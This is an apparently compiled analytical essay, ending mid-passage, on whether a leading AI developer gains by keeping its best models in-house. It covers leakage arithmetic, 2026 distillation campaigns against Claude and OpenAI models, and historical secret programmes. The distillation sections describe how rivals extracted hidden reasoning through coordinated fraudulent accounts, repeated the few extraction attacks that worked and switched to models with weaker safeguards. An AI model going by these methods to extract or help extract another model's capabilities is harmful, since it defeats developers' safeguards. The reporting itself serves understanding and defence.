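# Can a Technology Leader Stop Selling Access and Stay Ahead?

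## What is the case for keeping a technology in-house?

A frontier developer is an organisation that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the highest current capability. Most are companies that sell access to their systems. For example, OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT, and Anthropic charges businesses to use its Claude models. The income helps pay for the next system, but selling access also helps competitors copy the current one. They can buy access themselves, or collect what the system writes for other people, and use it to improve their own models.

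A developer that kept its best system to itself would give rivals less to copy and could use the system for its own research. It would also lose the income from sales, and perhaps lose its customers permanently. That loss would matter more to a company that depends on sales than to one with large advertising profits or to a government.

### Terms

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research report, defines *internal deployment* as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and *external deployment* as making it available to anyone else. A company that opens a model to a handful of banks has therefore deployed it externally. This is a *restricted release*, a term that also covers selling a weaker version and keeping the full one. Outsiders can learn about a system on the market from sources such as user reports, independent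 research and press coverage (*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). Internal use produces no such signals, so a rival may not know how far behind it is.

*Leakage* is any flow of capability or know-how from the leader to rivals, through copying, theft, departing staff or publication. Only some of it depends on sales. *Compute* is the computing capacity a developer uses to train and run its systems. It is limited, and a chip answering a customer's question cannot run an experiment at the same time.

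The *lead* is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Months are a convenient unit, but the same number of months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. *Model access for third parties*, an online post, illustrates this with rough projections of how much the best AI will speed up software research. In June 2028, the best internal model is projected to multiply the speed by 2.8, and a model three months older by about 2. By February 2029, the projected figures are 84 and 9, so the advantage from the same three months grows from 1.4 times to more than nine. These are guesses, and the post warns that they probably overstate the gap for users outside software research, but the point about months holds even if they are far off.

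### The argument in four steps

The case for keeping a technology in-house runs as follows.

1. Selling access to a system leaks capability to rivals.
2. A commercial developer cannot pay for its next system without selling access.
3. A commercial developer must therefore leak capability to rivals.
4. An actor with another source of money need not sell, so it can keep its best system in-house and stay ahead.

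Selling access surely leaks something, but how much is an open question. Rivals can distill the leader's model, which means training their own model on its outputs. They can also use the leader's model to do research. Whitfill, in *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, imagines that OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9, without having paid to develop the two models before it. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* argues more generally that one lab could hardly stay ahead if competitors could use every intermediate model. Neither source measures the leak. Rivals jumping forward soon after each release, or falling behind once the leader cuts them off, would be good evidence that it is large. If rivals without access reached the same capability on roughly the same schedule, the leak would look small.

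The claim about money is absolute, so a single company that stayed at the frontier for years on investors' money alone would refute it. Investors who pulled out as soon as revenue stalled would support it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Financial pressure came up in ten of the interviews as a reason to release. One start-up founder said that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and do it by showing revenue growth. Even a rich company can have far less money than its plans require. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

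Leakage matters most when a developer sells its *best* system, but the developer only has to sell *something* to pay its bills. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a forum essay on how a company might finance hidden research, points out that the company could keep charging for less capable models. Whitfill similarly expects companies to use their best models internally and sell weaker or narrower ones. If customers will pay enough for the second-best system, a commercial developer does not have to leak its best one, and step 3 fails for the system that matters most. If customers leave as soon as a rival offers something better, step 3 stands. Evidence about what buyers will pay for a model some months behind the frontier is therefore as important as any evidence about copying.

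The last step in the argument, from not needing to sell access to staying ahead, requires more than money. A government can finance very large projects, and a large technology company can pay for its AI work with profits from other businesses. Some of the researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues thought that labs inside such companies had more freedom to hold models back. But spies can still steal the system, staff can leave, and rivals can discover the same methods independently. Interviewees raised these points in three of the 25 conversations as reasons why secrecy would fail anyway. A secret programme that kept its lead for many years would support the last step, while one that lost its lead to theft or parallel discovery, or fell behind for lack of paying users, would be evidence against it.

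### Why a developer might want to stop

So far, selling looks like something a developer does because it must, and not selling like a privilege of the rich. Stix and colleagues argued in April 2025 that commercial developers would themselves come to prefer internal use. (Much of their report concerns existing law and the danger of unchecked power inside companies.)

Stix and colleagues predicted that AI companies might gradually reduce external deployment and focus on internal systems, for two reasons. First, AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers at an AI company. Once a system can do their job, a company could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and income from selling access might look small next to that. Second, the company with the best automated researchers improves its systems fastest, including those researchers, so whoever is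 ahead tends to get further ahead. In such a "winner takes all" race, it makes little sense to sell competitors the tool that decides the outcome.

They acknowledged that their evidence was thin. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before release. It finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 and made it public only in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. These cases show delay, but a company can delay a release for reasons other than keeping the technology from its rivals. OpenAI said it spent the GPT-4 months on safety research and testing. A company that wanted to keep the technology from its rivals would also hold it back for those six months, and its motive would become clear only later, if the release never came.

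Researchers closer to the work tended to agree with the prediction. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on how much of the model it released. Competitive advantage was the most common reason for expecting secrecy, mentioned in 12 interviews. Ten interviewees mentioned limited compute, and ten mentioned financial pressure as a reason to expect release. One estimated that $100,000 of compute might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. The sample is small and far from random (157 of the 182 people invited did not take part), so the reasons people gave are more useful than the counts.

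Later evidence supports the labour part of the argument. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Writing code is only part of research, but the company used to pay people to do it.

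The prediction about tapering is harder to judge. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Stix and colleagues expected that outcome, but for a different motive. The staff in Mills's account worry that nobody can control the models and are hardly concerned with rivals.

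Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, like Stix and colleagues, reasons from companies' incentives. Releasing a model takes work that doesn't help a company's own research, such as building safeguards and user interfaces, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners, and training the model to make slides. It may also provoke the public and the government if each new model threatens more jobs. Meanwhile, the extra revenue from today's model is small compared with the prize for reaching superintelligence first. Patel dislikes this result and proposes a law that would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days.

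### A simple model of the lead

Whether a developer gains by withholding comes down to two speeds, and a little arithmetic helps to keep them apart:

*Lead after T months = starting lead + (leader's pace − rival's pace) × T*

Pace here means months of progress per calendar month, with the leader's pace today set at 1.00. Selling access raises the leader's pace by bringing in money and user feedback, but it also raises the rival's pace because the rival can copy the technology. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how these effects combine.

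| | Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Lead after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader keeps selling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.0 months |
| The leader stops, and the rival has less to copy | 0.90 | 0.85 | 7.2 months |
| The leader stops, and the rival also takes over its customers | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.8 months |

The leader starts six months ahead each time. When it stops selling, it loses a tenth of its speed. If the rival loses more than that, the lead grows by 0.05 months every month, which makes 1.2 months over two years. If the rival picks up the abandoned customers, their money makes up for most of what it can no longer copy, and the lead shrinks by the same 1.2 months. So withholding widens the lead only if it slows the rival more than it slows the leader. (Strictly, the formula counts months of progress at today's speed. A rival moving at 0.85 would need about eight and a half calendar months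 to cover 7.2 of them.)

This treats copying as a fixed addition to the rival's speed, which is probably wrong, since a rival that is far behind has more to copy than one that has nearly caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper about leaders that slow down under an AI agreement, accounts for this by having the gap G change at the rate ν − a − δG, where ν is the leader's pace, a is the pace of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. If ν is greater than a, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ. If ν is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes the leader.

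Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leader that sells access moves at 1.00, the follower's own research runs at 0.80, and 4% of the gap leaks each month. The gap then settles at five months. If the leader stops selling, its pace drops to 0.90 and leakage halves to 2%. The gap still settles at five months, so the leader has given up its income without gaining a larger lead. If leakage falls to 1%, the gap settles at ten months. But if leakage stays at 2% and the leader's old customers raise the follower's own research to 0.88, it settles at one month. The gap changes slowly (at 2% leakage, it takes almost three years to get halfway to its final level), so the straight-line formula is accurate enough for a short race.

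Secrecy can slow a rival even when there is nothing to copy, because a firm won't speed up to meet a threat it cannot see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal progress becomes visible to rivals, and profitable, only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds. However, both equations assume that the follower must cover the same ground as the leader. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) make the same assumption in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, an economic model in which laggards must catch up with the best technology before they can compete for the lead. They contrast it with earlier models, in which outsiders always make the next innovation. If an outsider can jump straight to something better, even a long lead offers little protection, and keeping the old system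 secret does not help.

### A monopolist and a leader with close rivals

The customers in the last row of the table went to a rival because it was good enough to serve them. The same could happen to a leader whose rivals are six months behind, but not to a true monopolist. If a monopolist stops selling, its customers must go without or make do with something much worse, and their money does not go to anyone who could soon catch up.

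Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a lab with a long lead should sell its models at a high markup. A lab with a narrow lead may do better to keep its best model and use it to build software products that competitors cannot match with older models. This is nearly the opposite of the view that monopolists should withhold and close competitors should sell, but the two views conflict less than they seem to. The lab that keeps its model gives up its API business, in which other companies pay to run the model inside their own software, but it still sells products, so it need not lose all its customers to a rival. Big Technology concedes that the move would probably demolish API revenue, and notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has disavowed it.

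The leakage equation gives a further reason to doubt that a monopolist gains much by keeping its technology in-house. Suppose a developer sells freely and advances at pace 1.00, while a follower's own research runs at 0.40. If 4% of the gap leaks each month, the developer's lead would settle at 15 months. To hold a three-year lead, it would need monthly leakage below 2%. A developer that has kept such a lead for years while selling to all comers therefore has good evidence that selling does little to reduce its lead. It can afford to stop selling, but would gain less from doing so than a leader whose rivals are close behind.

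## How much capability does selling access give away?

In the leakage equation, the follower closed 4% of the gap each month. That invented figure covers everything a follower can learn from a leader, and a developer considering whether to stop selling access needs to know how much of that learning depends on sales. Distillation depends on sales most directly. Since February 2026, AI companies and the US government have published a good deal about how much distillation occurs, but much less about what it achieves.

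### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. To teach it a skill, a developer can show it good answers and adjust its parameters until those answers become more probable. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces this quantity:

*Loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)*

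Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Human experts can write the answers, but this is slow and expensive. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes the answers used to train another model (the student).

Suppose a company wants a model that repairs faulty software. It sends 100,000 repair tasks to the teacher, runs the repaired programs, discards the answers that fail and trains its student on the rest. If this works, the student gets better even at repairs that weren't in its training data, because the answers also include where the teacher looked first and when it ran a test.

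Selling access gives away more than outputs to imitate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four uses of a teacher model: writing new training material, supplying its step-by-step reasoning, cleaning data that the student's developer already has, and grading the student's work. Grading matters in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts hard problems and earns a reward for solving them. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether the student has translated a whole codebase into another programming language without breaking it takes a very capable grader.

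The company doesn't need the teacher's parameters for any of this. It only has to send questions and read answers, as every paying customer does. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a distiller's prompt, a request for careful data analysis that any business might make. The prompt looked suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Guarding the parameters therefore does not stop distillation, and a developer that refuses every such request will turn away real customers.

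A rival can also get a model's outputs without being a customer. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors got them from intermediaries that had logged their users' exchanges.

### What the rival gets

The most valuable material is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide it and show customers a summary at most. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for a Chinese financial news site, reports Anthropic's test of how much difference this makes. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the reasoning therefore lowered the student's score by 8.6 points,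 but its total gain is unknown without a score from before any distillation. It may have learned a lot even from the summaries.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a difference in the same direction when it trained a student model on coding and defensive security tasks. Anthropic's experiments also suggested that distilled reasoning can improve a student's abilities in biology or hacking even when the harvested conversations contain little about either. A developer that sells access for a few harmless purposes may therefore give away more than it intends.

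Answers don't contain the recipe for the model that wrote them, though. They don't reveal what data the developer used, how it designed the rewards, which experiments failed, or how it keeps thousands of chips running together. Nor do they supply the chips. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much compute it has for training. Distillation can bring a rival close to the teacher without giving it the means to build the teacher's successor. (It leaves the teacher's safeguards behind as well, which is the companies' main public objection to it.)

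A rival can also use the leader's model to help develop its own. Anthropic reported that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and to advance research on model architecture, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. This is close to what Whitfill feared, a follower that builds its next model with the leader's current one. Hiding the model's reasoning doesn't prevent this, because an AI laboratory can still use the model as a programming assistant. As models take over more of the work of AI research, this kind of use may come to give away more capability than training on the model's outputs does.

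### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer. By September it had attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories and published counts for five of them.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
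|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | – | no count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of the growth may come from better detection, and not every exchange became training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

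It is harder to say what these quantities could do for a model. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in the February account came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI put the entire set of worked examples used to train DeepSeek's R1 model at 6.4 billion. CNAS concludes that the tokens from the exchanges would exceed R1's set by orders of magnitude even if the three companies had divided them. But MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%, which would be 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length. The February figures therefore suggest a very large transfer to MiniMax and a modest one to DeepSeek.

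The US government went further than Anthropic. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it made development significantly faster and cheaper. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

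OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published at the end of that month, reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users reached 15,000 before OpenAI stopped the operation on July 28. The operation was tiny beside Alibaba's campaign, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, but the operators were after hidden reasoning, which is worth more per token than ordinary answers. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot.

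### How far to believe the accusers

Only the companies that run the models can see the traffic, so outsiders can't check these counts. The companies also have something to gain from them. Anthropic, which supports US export controls on chips, argued in its February post that people wrongly take China's rapid progress as proof that the controls don't work, when that progress depends in significant part on American models. A large effect from distillation would support that argument and also make Anthropic's models look better.

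Some attributions are better supported than others. Anthropic said it had matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI had published no technical evidence against Moonshot. OpenAI told Johnson it was withholding details for security reasons. Johnson also asked Moonshot for comment and printed no reply.

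The dates in the government's advisory don't match the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the distillation dates are wrong. They also inferred that distillation was the "core" of the strategy from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of effort but weak evidence of results.

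DeepSeek has denied the charge about R1. Its researchers told referees for *Nature*, which published the model's training method in 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web pages that included AI-written text. An early version, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with no worked examples to imitate. That is good evidence that a Chinese laboratory could make an important advance on its own, but it doesn't disprove what Anthropic says DeepSeek did in July 2026.

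When the first accusations appeared, Fortune (2026) also covered a dispute about what counts as wrongdoing. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a normal technique that developers routinely use on their own models. It objects to fraud, breach of its terms and access from countries where it doesn't sell. The distinction hardly affects the leader's advantage, since a rival that pays honestly learns just as much.

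Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict anything. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* explains why this is hard to answer. A laboratory might use an American model to write some early data, train a small specialised model on that data, and use the small model to process data for its main model. After several such stages, it is hard to tell how much the American model contributed to the main one.

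CNAS, which wants the government to act now, thinks that the companies' behaviour settles the broad question, because skilled firms in a fierce market wouldn't spend so much on distillation if it weren't worth the money. It also cites the weakness of China's industry for supplying expert training data, and a Fudan University researcher who said that Chinese AI companies must end their reliance on shortcuts. This is persuasive evidence that distillation helps, but not that it helps a lot. Copying is cheap compared with research, so it would be worth doing even if it saved a company only a few weeks.

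### Can a developer sell without leaking?

By late 2026, developers had begun to reduce how much capability leaks when they sell access. The argument for withholding access is based on the assumption that this loss is fixed.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reported that new defences had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The defences limit what customers can do with Claude's hidden reasoning, detect and block attempts to extract it, and make repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

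Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Anthropic called the evidence early, and one of the main restrictions applied only to accounts opened after August 31, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking* shows that the restriction covers every account that uses its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, through the API.

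A company can count only the extraction it notices, so if a distiller has an undiscovered method, the reported 90% cut is larger than the real one. The figure also covers only reasoning, and rivals can still get final answers and help with their research. Even a true 90% cut might leave plenty. If the 190 million exchanges reported in September fell by the same proportion, 19 million would remain, more than the total that Anthropic called industrial-scale in February. A rival limited to that many would presumably choose the most useful ones.

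OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes the company's defences and how it tests them. OpenAI's testers tried to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts, and according to O'Shei, their success rate fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a large improvement against the attacks in OpenAI's test, but real attackers can look for the few attacks that still work and repeat those. Anthropic described one laboratory that made more than 12,000 different attempts, nearly all of which failed, and then built a larger campaign on the few that had worked.

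Distillers can also switch to other models. Anthropic saw Zhipu give up on distilling the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time, and turn to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because their safeguards were weaker. This limits what any one developer can achieve through safeguards or by withholding its model. If two companies have equally good models and one stops selling access, followers can still distill the other's. Only a company well ahead of everyone else can keep followers from distilling the best model by withdrawing its own.

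Defences cost a developer money, but far less than leaving the market, because it can still keep most of its income. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' paid traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. Honest customers also have to adapt their software, and the defences occasionally block them by mistake. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

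### What would stopping save?

A developer that stops selling access prevents rivals from distilling its new models or using them as research assistants, but other leaks continue. CNAS treats industrial espionage as a separate Chinese effort alongside distillation, and spies don't need a product to be on sale. The Soviet Union stole atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project, which had no customers. Staff still leave and researchers still publish, although a company can forbid publication and keep selling. A rival that learns only that a method works can drop its other attempts and concentrate on that one.

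A leader that stops selling access today protects its next model but can do little to protect those it has already released. According to the US agencies, Moonshot's sources included gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, meaning one that anyone may download and run. OpenAI can't withdraw it. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has built a distilled model, other Chinese developers can freely distill that one.

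The leakage equation shows how much the lead depends on the share of leakage that comes from sales. In the earlier example, a leader that sold access settled at a lead of five months. Suppose that half of the 4% monthly leakage comes from sales. If the leader keeps selling and its defences block 90% of the leakage from sales, total leakage falls to 2.2% and the lead settles at about nine months. If it stops selling, leakage falls to 2%, but its research slows and the lead stays at five months. Even if stopping did not slow its research, the lead would be ten months, less than one month longer than if it kept selling with good defences.

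Under other assumptions, stopping sales preserves a larger lead. If sales cause three-quarters of the leakage and defences remove only half of that, a leader that keeps selling settles at a lead of eight months, while one that stops settles at ten, despite its slower research. The case for stopping therefore depends on sales being the main leak and defences being fairly weak. Anthropic's October figures suggest that defences are stronger than this, at least for hidden reasoning. Rivals' use of Claude in their own research supports both conditions.

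A real estimate of how many months Chinese developers gain by distilling American models would settle this question, but neither CNAS nor the US agencies offer one. CNAS explains that a proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software tests than on abstract puzzles, but they could have distilled software skills, or their developers could have put more effort into software because it sells. Epoch AI has found that distillation improved publicly available models on particular benchmarks, but those gains don't measure how many months of development it saved.

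Rivals can't distill a model they can't access, so a developer that keeps a model in-house for six months gets six months in which no rival learns from its answers. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not opened to the general public, while campaigns against its public models involved millions of exchanges. Restricted release seems to have kept distillers away from the best models, but it is unclear how much sooner they would have caught up if they had had access.

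The October defences may provide a better test. If they work as well as Anthropic reports, and if distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, Chinese models trained from autumn 2026 onwards should fall further behind. The test will be imperfect, because Chinese laboratories still have the data they collected earlier and can turn to less protected models. But if those laboratories keep pace through 2027, it will be hard to argue that selling access kept them close.

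## How long did secret state programmes keep their lead?

The argument's last step is that an actor that doesn't need customers can keep its best system in-house and stay ahead. Governments have come closest to trying this. They funded several important technologies with taxes, kept them secret and didn't sell them. The best-known cases are the atomic bomb, public-key cryptography, the Colossus codebreaking machines and stealth aircraft. The governments' leads ranged from about two years to more than thirty.

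A programme's secrecy can last longer or shorter than its lead. A government can keep a method secret for decades after outsiders have discovered it independently, and it can stay decades ahead in a technology the public already knows about.

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project gave the United States a nuclear monopoly that lasted a little over four years. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, dates it from the first American test on July 16, 1945 to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. The US government, with help from Britain and Canada, spent about $2 billion on the project at the time. Even adjusted for inflation, that is far less than the largest technology companies now invest in a year.

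American officials had expected their lead to last longer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave three estimates in three months of 1945, the last being 15 to 20 years. Physicists who had known their Soviet colleagues before the war tended to say five or six years. In September 1948 the CIA put the probable date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953. Gordin found that people with more access to secrets generally made worse guesses. Groves, for instance, knew that a trust under his control held 97% of the world's known uranium, but he didn't know how much more was in the ground or foresee how much hardship Stalin would impose on the Soviet Union to get it.

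Soviet physicists had begun their own research before any secrets reached them. David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet bomb, explained in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that physicists in several countries were following the same line of research. In 1941, two Soviet physicists calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, starting from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published openly.

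American secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov. He noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics, concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. Peierls retold the story in his 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books.

The Soviet Union made little use of stolen documents at first. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, so nobody acted on the report for almost a year. The Soviet bomb project stayed small until the bombing of Hiroshima, after which Stalin made it the country's top priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

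The spies helped most with the bomb's design. A simple atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium gives off too many stray neutrons for this and would blow itself apart before the pieces had fully met. Instead, explosives have to squeeze a plutonium core from all sides at once. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to study, so they learned of the problem from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory. He also gave them a detailed description of the American solution, which they copied in their first bomb.

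Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. Holloway's book estimates that the country could have built a bomb without spying by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. The Federation of American Scientists cites "some estimates" of about two years. An article in The New York Review of Books claims only that the spies' information on plutonium metallurgy must have saved months of trial and error. Gordin's book leaves open whether spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to check everything in case it was false.

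Two years is plausible because Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Without the plutonium design, the first bomb would have had to wait until then, unless Soviet designers had solved the plutonium problem themselves sooner. Luck also saved time. Soviet investigators found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town in 1945, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, reckoned that the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

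The hydrogen bomb gives some idea of what happens without spies. Fuchs had reported on one early meeting about it, but the ideas discussed there turned out to be wrong. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in November 1955. That lead of three years was shorter than the one that spies had helped to close. By the 1950s the Soviet Union had reactors and thousands of trained staff, and had less need to steal. (Holloway found no evidence of later leaks about the hydrogen bomb, but spies can stay hidden for a long time. Historians identified a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, only after 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).)

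### Public-key cryptography

Two people who want to exchange coded messages normally need to share a secret key, and somebody has to deliver it. By the 1960s armed forces were delivering so many keys that the work had become a serious expense. The British government paid a few mathematicians at GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, to look for a cheaper method.

In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, James Ellis recalls that he, like everyone else, thought secure messages were impossible without a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report, whose unknown author proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver would know the noise and could subtract it. In January 1970, Ellis proved that written messages could be secured in a similar way, using lookup tables far too large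 for anyone to build.

GCHQ's mathematicians and engineers looked for a practical version for three years without success. Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, found one in 1973 after thinking about it at home for an evening. In his scheme the recipient chooses two prime numbers, P and Q, and announces only their product, N. The sender turns a message M into

*C = Mᴺ mod N*

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. To read the message, the recipient finds numbers P′ and Q′ such that P × P′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by Q − 1, and Q × Q′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by P − 1. Then C to the power P′ gives the message's remainder on division by Q, and C to the power Q′ gives its remainder on division by P. Together they identify M.

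If P = 3 and Q = 5, then N = 15. To send the message 7, the sender computes 7¹⁵ mod 15, which is 13. The recipient gets P′ = 3 and Q′ = 1. Since 13³ leaves 2 on division by 5, and 13 leaves 1 on division by 3, the message is 7, the only number below 15 with both remainders. Anyone can factorise 15, but with primes hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper would face a very hard problem. A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, added a way for two people to agree on a key in public. One sends xᵃ and the other sends xᵇ (again as remainders). Both can then work out xᵃᵇ, but a listener who doesn't know a or b cannot.

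Nobody used any of this work. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks said that GCHQ shared his idea with allied agencies but decided it would cost too much to build. It would have needed special hardware and still run slowly. Cocks thinks the decision was correct at the time.

The lead was short. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working openly at Stanford, published Williamson's second method in November 1976, about two years after he thought of it. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT wrote up essentially Cocks's method in April 1977, less than three and a half years after his internal report. The lead on Ellis's general idea lasted longest, at about six years. *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) dates the first commercial products to around 1985.

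GCHQ kept its secret until 1997, two decades after it had lost its lead. By then outsiders had gone further in some directions. Ellis acknowledges that nobody in the secret world had anticipated one large family of published schemes, although these proved weak. According to Cocks, GCHQ had also worried about how to prove who had sent a message, and Ellis found a solution in Diffie and Hellman's first paper. The evidence that GCHQ was first comes from its own documents, but *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Diffie, its main rival, accepts that both groups made the discovery.

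### A secret inside a published cipher

Another discovery in the same field, made by the company IBM, gave a much longer lead. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The cipher IBM designed became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 after the NSA, its signals intelligence agency, had given technical advice. The government published the whole cipher, but IBM withheld the reasons for its design.

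Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally explained them. IBM's team had known since 1974 how to break many ciphers with a technique now called differential cryptanalysis. A cipher of this kind combines the message with a secret key using "exclusive or" (⊕), an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. An attacker who doesn't know the key k can still compare two messages, a and b:

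*(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b*

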